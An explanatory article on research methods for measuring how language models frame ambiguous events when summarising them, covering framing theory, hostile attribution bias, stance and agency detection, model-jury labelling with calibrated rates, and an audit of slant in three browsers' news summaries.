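# Measuring how language models interpret ambiguous events when they summarize them

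## What is a charitable or uncharitable reading of an event?

People use large language models to summarise news stories, workplace complaints, court papers and long message threads. Many of these records describe an *ambiguous event*, which is one where the record supports more than one account of what someone did, why, or who was to blame. Each account is a *reading*. In its summary, a model can pick one reading, report several, or leave the matter open. Researchers have begun to measure which of these a model does when nobody has asked it for a slant. They borrow partly from people who study news, who usually call this kind of choice framing, and partly from psychologists who study how people guess at each other's motives.

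An invented incident makes the problem concrete. A phone video, twenty seconds long and without sound, shows a crowd at the edge of a road. A police officer and a protester walk towards each other. They collide, and the protester falls. Other people block the view of the officer's arms. Here are three summaries, none of which contradicts anything in the video:

- Excusing: "Trying to keep the crowd out of traffic, an officer bumped into a protester, who fell."
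- Condemning: "An officer knocked a protester to the ground to break up the march."
- Open: "An officer and a protester collided and the protester fell; the cause is unclear from the video."

A few words make the difference. "Bumped into" implies an accident, while "knocked" takes the protester as its object and so presents the officer as doing something to someone. In the excusing version, the fall gets its own clause, "who fell", which names no cause. Leaving out the officer as well produces a familiar kind of headline, "Protester falls at march". Both the excusing and the condemning versions also include a motive, which can only have come from the writer because a silent video doesn't show what the officer wanted. Order matters too. The excusing version opens with the traffic, which gives the reader a good reason for the officer's movement before the collision.

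In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky ran three studies in which participants read about accidents in either agentive wording (like "she broke the vase") or non-agentive wording (like "the vase broke"), then judged how much to blame the person involved and how much that person should pay. Posavec's *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* summarizes the pair's well-known 2010 result as showing that agentive wording increased both the blame and the payment. The effect may be less consistent than that, since Posavec's own follow-up found more blame for only some of the accident descriptions and no effect on punishment for any of them.

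What a writer believes about an event also influences their choice of verb. In the first study of *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an intentional, an accidental or a bystander version of an event and then described it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional used agentive verbs more often. A writer's wording is therefore some evidence of how they interpret an event, even if they never state their interpretation.

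Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss how word order affects sentences such as "girls are as good as boys at math", where the group named second becomes the standard of comparison. Participants inferred that the groups were unequal, yet when asked directly, they rated the sentences as fairly egalitarian. They seem not to have noticed their own inference. Newer evidence suggests that the effect is not inevitable. "The officer collided with the protester" is grammatically asymmetric in the same way, though a collision involves both parties equally.

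### What a frame is

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the idea its standard name, "frame", in *Frame Analysis* (1974). He called any slice of ongoing activity a "strip", and used "frame" for the principles by which people organise a strip into a situation they can understand. The video is a strip, and someone who watches it and sees "an accident" has applied a frame, usually without noticing. Persson (2023), in a Swedish essay of the same name, quotes Goffman's starting point that what seems to be going on may turn out to be a joke, an accident, a mistake or something else.

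Goffman's frames are part of people's experience, but studying summaries requires a definition that researchers can apply to a text. Most work uses the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993), which describes framing as "selection and salience". A writer selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to promote a view of it. That view can include a definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, or several of these. In Entman's example, American foreign news used a cold war frame that presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause and as aggressors, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

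The incident at the march could fill the same four slots in two ways.

| Function | Frame that excuses the officer | Frame that condemns him |
|---|---|---|
| Define a problem | A crowd too close to traffic | Police using force on a march |
| Name a cause | A crush in which people bumped into each other | The officer's choice to push through |
| Make a moral judgement | Nobody did wrong | The officer did wrong |
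| Suggest a remedy | Barriers along the road | An inquiry into the officer |

A one-sentence summary will rarely do all four, and Entman does not require it to. The condemning sentence above covers only the problem and the cause, but most readers will infer the judgement.

What a text omits can affect its readers as much as what it emphasizes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the text described the option with a certain outcome as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when the text described the same option as 400 people dying. Both descriptions were true, but each left out the number that the other gave. Entman also cautions that a frame researchers find in a text may not influence its readers, who bring frames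 of their own, and this applies to summaries too.

From here on, a *frame* is the choices of wording, emphasis, order and omission by which a text favours one reading. Detecting frames with software is a separate, difficult problem.

### Error, sentiment, stance and frame

It is easy to mix up a frame with three other properties of a text that researchers also measure.

A factual error contradicts the record. If a summary says the protester threw a punch and nobody in the video throws one, that is an error rather than a matter of framing. Invented motives are harder to classify. "To break up the march" contradicts nothing in the video, but a strict fact-checker could still remove it as unsupported. Framing can differ even when no motive is given. The video supports both "An officer walked into a protester, who fell" and "A protester walked into an officer and fell", because both people were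 walking, but the first implies that the officer was to blame and the second that the protester was.

Neither sentence contains an angry word. Researchers often estimate sentiment, the emotional tone of a text, by counting positive and negative words. This method can miss blame completely, since "He saw me coming" contains no emotional word but accuses someone of acting on purpose. It can also rate a text as negative when the text blames nobody, as in "a frightening, painful fall after a collision that nobody could have avoided". Entman made this complaint about content analysis long before language models, writing that coders often count positive and negative messages without asking which of them stand out. Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, faced the same problem in scoring people's explanations of why someone had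 acted badly towards them. Word-list programs can report the share of "negative affect" words in an answer, but they do not measure attributed hostility and cannot use the context that a short answer depends on.

Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target. It comes closer to blame, but the result depends on which target is chosen. Take the sentence "Police have handled these marches well all summer, but on Saturday an officer knocked a protester to the ground." Its stance towards the police is favourable, so a classifier that looked only for attitudes to the police would miss its unfavourable reading of the collision.

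A summary can therefore be accurate, calm and neutral in its stated attitude, and still assign blame. Adding a few facts from the other side doesn't help much. Entman argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because scattered opposing facts don't give readers a rival account that is equally noticeable. For example, the condemning summary would still assign blame if "the officer denies wrongdoing" were added at the end.

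Hedging has the same weakness, and models show it too. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots 24 ambiguous social situations, such as a supervisor turning cold or a date who laughed all evening and then left without mentioning another, and got 72 answers. To count as leaving the matter open, an answer had to admit the uncertainty, avoid settling on one interpretation, and give no advice that assumed one. Nine answers did so. The other 63 used words like "maybe" or "possibly" but were still built around a single favoured interpretation. One author did the coding and the models date from March 2025, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the distinction between hedging an interpretation and leaving the matter open is still useful. "The officer may have knocked the protester down to break up the march" is a hedged accusation, quite different from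 the open summary.

### Charitable to whom?

A *charitable reading* assigns the actor less blame or a better motive than other readings the record allows, and an *uncharitable reading* assigns more blame or a worse motive. Both must be consistent with the record. If a second camera had recorded the officer shoving with both hands, "bumped into" would be a mistake rather than a charitable reading.

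Whether a reading is charitable also depends on which party one considers. "A protester walked into an officer and fell" is charitable to the officer but uncharitable to the protester, who now looks careless or worse. This trade-off is common in two-sided disputes, so the statement "this model is charitable" is incomplete unless it specifies which party benefits. Some readings treat both parties alike. "The crowd surged and pushed the two together" excuses them both and blames the crowd, while a summary saying that both wanted a fight would be uncharitable to both.

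A summary that is kind to the police isn't necessarily right-wing, nor is one that is kind to protesters necessarily left-wing, because people's readings of a protest can depend on its cause. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) showed participants a video of a demonstration. They led half to believe that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside an abortion clinic, and the other half that they were protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the US military's policy at the time, which barred openly gay people from serving. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, the police claimed that the demonstrators had threatened onlookers and blocked their way, the demonstrators claimed that they had been engaged in impassioned advocacy, and participants had to decide from the footage. People who shared a cultural outlook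 disagreed sharply with each other when they believed the protest was about different things.

The footage and the police claim stayed the same, so the difference lay in whom people gave the benefit of the doubt. Someone on the political right or left might side with the police at one march and the protesters at another. If a model's summaries excuse officers at every kind of march, the model leans towards officers, but if they excuse officers only when the marchers support one side's causes, it has a political lean. Distinguishing the two requires inputs that differ only in the marchers' cause, so a single incident is not enough.

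### A default is a distribution

Two summaries of the same video description by the same model will probably differ, because models normally choose each word with some randomness. One summary is therefore weak evidence of a tendency. The *default reading* is the reading that a model's summaries favour over many samples, when the request asks for no particular slant. To find it, researchers estimate the share of summaries that give each reading. If 70 of 100 summaries of the incident excuse the officer, 5 condemn him and 25 leave the cause open, the default is the excusing reading. One user in twenty would still get a condemning summary, and a screenshot of that summary would not establish the model's general tendency. The size of the majority also matters, because a model that splits 51 to 49 and one that splits 98 to 2 may have the same default but describe officers very differently.

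Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a similar method to measure a default, with sentence completions in place of summaries. In their scenario, Stephan works at an insurance company and learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. The scenario has four endings, in which he keeps quiet or reports it to his employer, the regulator or a newspaper. For each ending, the researchers had Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times. A wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues appeared in 0 to 1 percent of the model's completions, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent of human participants' answers in an earlier study. The model's figure rose to between 55 and 93 percent when the researchers added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, but stayed between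 0 and 7 percent when they added a control sentence about his moving an armchair.

So the model could produce the hostile reading but almost never did when given the original story. A single completion could not have shown this. The grudge result also shows that a default is specific to a particular record, since changing one sentence of the input may greatly change the distribution of readings. Yuan and colleagues took only one answer per model for each situation, so their count indicates that closing off ambiguity is common across situations but cannot establish a model's default for any one of them.

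### Hostile attribution bias

Psychologists tested people this way decades before anyone tested models. *Hostile attribution bias* is the tendency to see hostile intent in acts that are ambiguous or harmless. The usual test is a vignette, a very short story in which someone causes harm but their intent is unclear. NICHD, the US child-health institute, gives the example of being bumped from behind, which is similar to the incident at the march. The participant explains why the other person did it, and a researcher codes the answer.

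Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015), in *Hostile attributional bias and aggressive behavior in global context*, followed 1,299 children in nine countries for four years and gave each child ten such vignettes. In all twelve groups studied, children were more likely to predict an aggressive response to a situation when they saw hostile intent in it. Children with higher bias scores later had more behaviour problems, as rated by themselves and their mothers, even after the researchers allowed for earlier aggression.

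Dodge and colleagues coded answers as either benign or hostile. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* added a category for unclear answers, so its three categories match the three summaries of the video. The researchers read young children four stories, about a ruined drawing or a snatched toy for instance, and coded 58 percent of the explanations as benign and 15 percent as hostile, which made the charitable reading the most common. When a child's first answer pointed neither way, which happened 37 percent of the time, the experimenter made the child choose between a benign and a hostile explanation. A forced choice like that can produce a reading that the child did not have, and a survey item that makes a model choose between "on purpose" and "by accident" can do the same.

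The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, which Lyu and colleagues wanted to score by machine, also includes unambiguous cases, a feature worth copying. Of its fifteen vignettes, five are ambiguous, five describe clearly deliberate acts and five describe clear accidents. The clear cases distinguish someone who sees malice in all fifteen from someone who recognises the accidents and sees malice only where the text leaves room for it. They would also distinguish a model that excuses everybody from one that excuses people only where the text leaves room for it. Wu and Shi similarly point out that clinical research has mostly concerned people who see too much hostility, but that their method can also detect when someone sees too little.

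## How can a frame be detected in the text of a summary?

To find a model's default reading, researchers have to classify hundreds or thousands of summaries, so they need a procedure that gives each text a label or a number. Most of these procedures come from research on news and are older than chatbots. Some detect only which side of an issue a text is about. Others detect attitudes, or grammar that hides who did something. In the newest procedures, researchers ask a language model whether a text is framed at all.

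### Frame categories

Social scientists traditionally write a codebook of the frames that occur in debates about one issue, and trained readers mark each article for those frames. A codebook for smoking is little use for immigration, so *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) used one list of 15 categories for every issue, including economics, morality, fairness and equality, crime and punishment, and health and safety. Nineteen undergraduates read thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. In each article, they highlighted every passage that suggested a category and chose one category as the primary frame.

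The student coders often disagreed. Two of them marked the same passages of a *Denver Post* editorial on immigration as economic, but one coded the opening paragraph as a policy prescription and the other coded it as public opinion. Training improved agreement on the primary frame, but agreement on the highlighted passages stayed low, at 0.08 to 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although this measure penalises even small differences in where a passage starts or ends. Card and colleagues regard much of the disagreement as legitimate, since one article can suggest different frames to different readers.

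The list is still in use. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) applied it to 300 Brazilian news articles. Models now do some of the labelling. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 1,000 articles on every category and found an average of 3.7 frames per article.

For ambiguous events, though, the categories have a basic weakness, which *Decoding News Narratives* (2024) describes as mixing up topics with frames. In the march example from the previous section, "An officer bumped into a protester" and "An officer knocked a protester to the ground" could both go under health and safety, or both under crime and punishment. A researcher couldn't tell from either category which summary blamed the officer.

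### Stance detection

*A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021) defines stance detection as classifying a text's position towards a target, usually as favour, against or neither. The text doesn't have to mention the target. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) discusses a tweet that attacks Mitt Romney when the target is Barack Obama, his opponent for the US presidency. The tweet's tone is negative, but the writer probably favours Obama. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone and supportive in stance.

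Stance is harder to detect in news articles than in tweets because reporters rarely state a view outright. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) therefore prompts the model to check which side's quotations the article emphasises. It also gives the model separate stance labels for the headline, the opening, the conclusion and the quotations.

The target can be a whole proposition, which helps in detecting blame. For the incident at the march, "the police" is too broad a target, but "the officer is to blame for the protester's fall" is about right. The condemning summary supports that proposition, the excusing one opposes it and the open one does neither. A second proposition blaming the protester would identify summaries that blame both people. However, a classifier trained on political arguments may well return "neither" for a calm sentence that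 assigns blame only through its verb, so a researcher has to examine the grammar to detect that blame.

### Grammatical markers of blame

Ziems and Yang (2021), in *To Protect and To Serve?*, built software to detect *entity framing*, the way a text portrays a particular person rather than the whole issue. They ran it on 82,000 news articles about more than 7,000 killings by US police. The software first identifies which words, including pronouns, refer to the victim and which to the officer. It then follows the grammatical links between words, so it can attach "killer" in "killer cop" to the officer rather than the victim, and treat "white" as describing the victim in "white man" but not in "white car".

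Conservative and liberal outlets chose different details. About 59 percent of articles from conservative outlets mentioned that the victim was armed, compared with 44 percent from liberal ones. Liberal outlets mentioned the victim's race about twice as often (43 percent against 21). The difference was larger among killings where the detail in question was true, so the outlets were not simply covering different events.

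The software also counts passives, which come in two kinds. "He was killed by police" is an *agentive passive*, which moves the police to the end of the sentence but still names them. "He was killed" is an *agentless passive*, which leaves them out. Conservative outlets used agentless passives about the victim 61 percent more often per word than liberal outlets did. Part of that difference arose because conservative outlets wrote more about the victim in general, but the difference was still 39 percent after the researchers adjusted for this. They checked the frame detection, though not the passive counts, against one person's coding of 50 articles. More than 70 percent of the software's detections were correct for most frames, and 66 percent were correct for race.

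A sentence can omit the agent without being passive. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) lists four constructions that can obscure responsibility for a police killing and compares them with a plain active sentence.

| Construction | Example | What happens to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Active | A police officer killed a man | Named as the one who acted |
| Agentive passive | A man was killed by a police officer | Still named, but at the end |
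| Agentless passive | A man was killed | Missing |
| Nominalization (an action turned into a noun) | A deadly officer-involved shooting | Mentioned, but in an unclear role |
| Intransitive verb | A man died | Missing, along with the act of killing |

These constructions differ in how much they affect readers. In an online experiment with 2,402 people, versions of a news story that didn't name the officer as the killer lowered the share who held him morally responsible by 9 percentage points, even though they included the phrase "officer-involved shooting". The agentive passive had no significant effect. A detector that treats all passives alike therefore combines a form that changes readers' judgements with one that may not.

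An agentless passive can also be neutral. If nobody knows who fired, "a man was killed" is the natural wording. When Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared television coverage of police killings with coverage of other homicides, they kept only the homicide stories that identified a suspect, so that the reporter could have named somebody. They found at least one obscuring construction in 35.6 percent of stories about police killings and 28.8 percent of stories about the other homicides. The equivalent check for a summary is whether the source names the agent. If it does and the summary doesn't, the omission favours whoever did the act. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) classifies this omission the same way in its catalogue of slanting techniques.

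A text with few passives can still be unfair. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three recent models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) rewrite 2,000 news articles both as summaries and as stories told by an assigned narrator. Agentless passives made up 11.6 percent of the predicates in the articles, 9.6 percent in the summaries and 5.9 percent in the stories. By this measure, the stories are the clearest about who did what. But when the same three models judged each other's work, they found that 8.3 percent of the stories had omitted, without good reason, the person who did a harmful act, compared with 1.4 percent of the summaries.

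One of the articles reported that a man had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and then allegedly raped her. In the story, they talk, and the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". That sentence is active, but its subject is the conversation rather than the man, so counting passives would not flag it. The low rate for summaries is reassuring, at least for these models and for news articles that state clearly who acted.

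Researchers can instead ask a model to look for blame directly, but the model then makes other errors. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026) describes two in an audit of French headlines. One headline reported that an armed man who killed himself at a courthouse had been looking for "mafia judges". The model labelled this as blame, although the accusation was the man's, not the newspaper's. It also missed the accusation in a headline saying that destroying the planet is still very profitable at TotalEnergies, the French oil company. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, also acknowledges that its model detects too little blame. Confusing reported accusations with endorsed ones would be especially damaging when analysing summaries of disputes, which contain many reported accusations.

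### A jury of models

In *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025, revised 2026), Pastorino and Moosavi ask the broader question of whether a summary is framed at all. They call a summary framed if it presents the article through an identifiable "interpretive lens", for example by selective emphasis, evaluative wording or assigning responsibility, and not framed if it conveys the core event without one. In one of their pairs, about meat in South Africa, the human-written summary reports a study's finding that shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

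They took 15,499 summaries, written by 27 systems, from two papers published in 2024. The summaries are of BBC articles from XSum, a standard dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence human summary. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) labelled every summary as framed or not framed, using the prompt that had worked best in *Decoding News Narratives*, and the majority label was used. An expert in linguistics then labelled 320 randomly chosen summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure.

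The jury and the expert labels agreed with a kappa of 0.616. Cohen's *kappa* measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. If the jury and the expert each call half of the summaries framed, they will agree on half of them by chance. Agreement on 81 percent then gives a chance-corrected score of (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.62, which is about what Pastorino and Moosavi found. If each side called only 10 percent of the summaries framed, chance agreement would be 82 percent, so agreement on 81 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

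By a common convention, 0.616 counts as substantial agreement, but the jury and the expert still disagree on roughly one summary in five. The paper doesn't report how often two experts working separately would agree, so it's hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from errors by the jury and how much from a vague question.

### What the calibrated rate does

Pastorino and Moosavi use the expert labels to correct for the jury's errors. The expert agreed with the jury on 77.8 percent of the summaries it called framed, and considered 16.3 percent of those it called not framed to be framed. Each summary therefore gets a value of 0.778 if the jury called it framed and 0.163 if it did not. A system's *calibrated framing rate* is the mean value of its summaries.

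Suppose that the jury calls 60 of 100 summaries by system A framed, and 40 of 100 by system B:

- System A: 0.60 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.163 = 0.532
- System B: 0.40 × 0.778 + 0.60 × 0.163 = 0.409

The formula equals 0.163 + 0.615 × the share of summaries that the jury calls framed, so it multiplies the gap between any two systems by 0.615. A gap of 20 percentage points becomes one of about 12. The result also cannot be below 0.163 or above 0.778. Even if a system wrote a thousand neutral summaries and the jury labelled them all correctly, its framing rate would be 16.3 percent.

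Both values come from a pool of summaries by many systems, but a "not framed" label from the jury is surely less likely to be wrong for a system that rarely frames anything than for one that does so constantly. The formula uses 16.3 percent for every system, which pulls their estimated rates towards the middle. If the jury misses the same share of framed summaries and raises the same share of false alarms for every system, the true gaps between systems are wider than even those in the jury's raw counts. The calibrated rates are a sensible estimate for the pool as a whole, but they probably understate how much systems differ.

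### What the jury found

Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA mostly had higher framing rates than human-written summaries of the same articles. Small, older systems such as BART were often below the human rate, and Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that this lower rate is partly because their summaries are too poor to convey any frame clearly. Within a family of models, however, the larger versions tended to have slightly lower framing rates.

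Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Systems fine-tuned on XSum had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same systems without it. This makes sense, because the training teaches a model to imitate the BBC's own summary sentences.

Framing rates varied by topic for humans as well as models. The calibrated rate for human-written summaries was about 53 percent for political news, the highest of six topics, and 31 percent for health and science, the lowest. The formula implies that the jury labeled about 60 percent of the political summaries and 24 percent of the health and science summaries as framed. Nearly all of the more capable models exceeded the human rate for political news, and many exceeded it for health and science. A framing rate is therefore hard to interpret without a human baseline for the same topic.

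Length may explain some of the gap between models and humans. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed texts 83, while the human summaries are single sentences, which have less room for a frame. But the correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19), so length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The age of the data is a bigger reason for caution, because the summaries come from 2024 or earlier and the systems include GPT-2, from 2019. The method could be applied to current models, but these results don't cover them.

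### Adding a direction

Even a perfect jury would not record whom the frame favours, which matters most here. In the previous section, 70 of the imaginary model's 100 summaries excused the officer and 5 condemned him. Suppose 70 of a second model's 100 summaries condemn him and 5 excuse him. The jury would call 75 of each model's summaries framed, and both models would have a calibrated rate of 0.624 despite their opposite defaults.

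Some newer methods do record a direction for each person or group. *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (2025) assigns each entity in an article one or more of 22 roles, grouped under protagonist, antagonist and innocent. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) describes a shared competition that set this task in five languages. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025) extracts causes and effects from headlines and compares who appears in each. In coverage of the Middle East, CNN tended to cast Hamas as the attacker, while Al Jazeera tended to cast Israel as the attacker.

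The three main roles would separate the two models above, but separating a clumsy officer from a malicious one requires a scale. One already exists for the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, the set of vignettes from the previous section. Lyu and colleagues gave models people's written answers and asked for a hostility score from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the writer saw the act as an accident, a 3 as deliberate to some degree but not meant to harm, and a 5 as deliberate and meant to harm.

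This scale wasn't designed for summaries, but it could be applied to them. The excusing summary of the march ("bumped into") would get a 1. The condemning one ("knocked a protester to the ground to break up the march") would get about a 3, because it attributes a purpose to the officer but not a wish to injure. With the open summaries left out, the first model would average 1.13 and the second 2.87, so the scale would separate two models that the framing rate could not.

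The scale would need three changes to work for summaries. No rating fits a summary that leaves the intent open, because a 3 means "partly deliberate", not "unclear", so the scorer needs a separate label for such summaries. The scale also measures hostility but not blame. An officer who ran through a crowd without looking would get a 1, although many people would hold him responsible. The questionnaire asks participants to rate blame separately, and a scale for summaries should do the same. Finally, the officer and the protester each need their own scores.

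The automated scores matched human ones well. Lyu and colleagues used answers from 170 adults, half of whom had a traumatic brain injury. Two trained people had already scored the answers. The researchers fine-tuned two models on half of the participants and tested them on the rest. The table gives the correlations with the average human score, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. The new sample is 146 undergraduates whose answers different people had scored.

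| Scorer | Original sample | New sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.93 | above 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, not fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Flan-T5-Large, fine-tuned | 0.87 | above 0.75 |
| Flan-T5-Large, not fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| One human rater against the other | about 0.87 | 0.90 |

The best model did as well as a second human on the original sample, but every model did worse on the new one. A high correlation could also hide a constant error, such as scoring everything one point too high. There was no such error in the original sample, where the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and the humans gave the same average scores to two decimal places, 1.90 for people with a brain injury and 1.71 for the others.

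These correlations compare each participant's average over many answers, so individual errors could cancel out. The score for any single summary would probably be less reliable. This matters less for measuring a default reading, as long as the errors don't all go in the same direction. A more serious difference is that people who answer the questionnaire state a motive openly, while a summary may convey one only through its choice of verb. Researchers would have to check the scale against human scores of real summaries before relying on it.

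Judging the direction of a distortion is also harder than detecting one. Park and colleagues asked their judges whether each distortion reduced or increased someone's responsibility. In one story about a computer virus, two judges agreed that the retelling had weakened a link between cause and effect, but one decided that this made the perpetrator look worse and the other that it favoured nobody.

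## How does a summary change the slant of the article it summarises?

A summary may be slanted because the article is. If an article about the march blames the officer for the protester's fall, a faithful summary will blame him too. To isolate the model's effect, researchers score the article and its summary with the same classifier or prompt. The difference between the two scores is the *source-to-summary shift*.

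Over many articles, the scores form a table of transitions from article to summary. Suppose that 40 of 100 articles blame the officer and 60 leave the cause open. If 12 of the 40 get open summaries and 3 of the 60 get summaries that blame him, the model has removed blame from 30 percent of the blaming articles and added it to 5 percent of the open ones. These rates have different denominators, so neither gives the overall change, which is a drop from 40 articles that blame the officer to 31 summaries that do.

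### An audit of three browsers

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to the summary features of three web browsers: Chrome (which uses Gemini), Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet. The study sampled political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, a script opened every article in every browser and requested the default summary, starting a new conversation each time. All three browsers returned usable summaries for 13,777 articles, or 41,331 summaries in total. The sample leaves out Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages.

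GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rated the ideology of each article and each summary from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). It also rated their stance towards each of the two main parties, and their anger and fear. A separate classifier labelled texts as negative or not. The table gives averages over the three browsers.

| Measure | Reduced, where the article had it | Introduced, where the article lacked it |
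|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Stance for or against a party | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Of the neutral articles, 94.7 percent got neutral summaries, so the other 5.3 percent must have got slanted ones. The 2.6 percent therefore looks like an average of the leftward and rightward rates. Even so, slanted articles lost their slant about six times as often as neutral articles gained one.

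The result for fear is the weakest. To see how a summary could add fear, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed none but whose summaries all did. Most often, the summaries stated a criticism or threat more directly and with less hedging. One article began with firefighters having a fire under control, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out. The researchers found a similar pattern in 159 articles whose summaries were all more negative than the original. These summaries kept the criticism but dropped most of the mitigating context. This matters for blame because mitigating context often supports a charitable reading. Some of the factual errors in the audit also made an actor look worse. According to one summary, Donald Trump had not attempted to reconcile with Nikki Haley, his former rival for the Republican nomination, or her supporters, although the article said that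 he had made few attempts.

### Which slants the browsers removed

The browsers neutralised 41.2 percent of articles favourable to Republicans but 22.6 percent of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the two rates were nearly equal, at 34.9 and 33.3 percent. Edge reduced the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones, while in Chrome and Comet the two rates were within about two points of each other.

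This could be political bias, but Xia and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on reading 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Articles that favour a party often do it through positive framing, selective emphasis or quotations from one side, which a summary can easily drop. Hostile articles tend to consist of substantive criticism, which a summary has to report to cover the article at all.

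That alone would predict the same gap for Democrats. The researchers' second observation may explain why no such gap appears. Hostility to Democrats was often a side theme in an article that mainly supported Republicans, so it easily dropped out of the summary, whereas articles hostile to Republicans tended to be about little else. The labels fit this explanation. Of the anti-Democratic articles, 27 percent were also pro-Republican, but only 14 percent of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

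The explanation rests on only twenty articles and doesn't account for Edge's larger gap. To examine that gap, the researchers compared 15 sets of summaries of the same articles. In one case, Comet reported that the article argues that blaming Trump is misleading, while Edge first wrote that it discusses whether Trump is responsible and then gave the argument. Edge usually introduces its summaries as "clear, concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6 percent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content.

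### Regression to the mean

Classifier errors could account for part of the shift. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 articles are slanted and that a classifier mislabels 10 percent of texts at random. It will label 180 articles as slanted, 90 correctly and 90 by mistake. If every summary keeps its article's slant and the classifier makes fresh errors on the summaries, it will label as slanted the summaries of 81 of the 90 slanted articles and 9 of the 90 neutral ones. Half of the 180 articles will therefore seem to have become neutral.

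This is *regression to the mean*. When researchers pick out cases for their extreme scores on a noisy measure, the next scores tend to be closer to average, because some of the extreme scores were errors. The same errors also make neutral articles seem to gain slant. In the example, 90 of the 820 articles labelled neutral (11 percent) get summaries labelled slanted. Noise alone produces the apparent 50 percent reduction and 11 percent introduction of slant, even though they look like strong evidence of toning down.

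The audit's classifier is noisy enough to affect its results. On a check of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2 and a human annotator agreed on 80 percent of the ideology labels. Two humans agreed on 79 percent, so the difficulty lies partly in the task. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale, such as "neutral" and "moderately left", and these can move a text in or out of the slanted group.

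However, this kind of noise does not change the total. In the example, the classifier finds 180 slanted articles and 180 slanted summaries. The totals in the audit are therefore a better test than the transition rates, and Xia and colleagues give the counts for every label.

| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 |
| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 |
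| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 |
| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 |

The number of slanted texts fell by 36 percent in Edge, 18 percent in Chrome and only 5 percent in Comet. Comet's results show most clearly why relying on transition rates can mislead. It reduced the slant of 19 percent of right-leaning articles, yet produced almost as many right-leaning summaries as there were right-leaning articles, because other articles became right-leaning when summarised. Edge's asymmetry remains clear in these counts, with right-leaning texts falling by 48 percent and left-leaning ones by 25 percent. In Chrome and Comet, the number of left-leaning texts fell somewhat more than the number of right-leaning ones.

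The same calculation changes the picture for the parties. The last column below is the average fall across the three browsers.

| Text | Articles neutralised | Fall in total number |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 41.2% | 27% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 22.6% | 18% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 34.9% | 13% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 33.3% | 27% |

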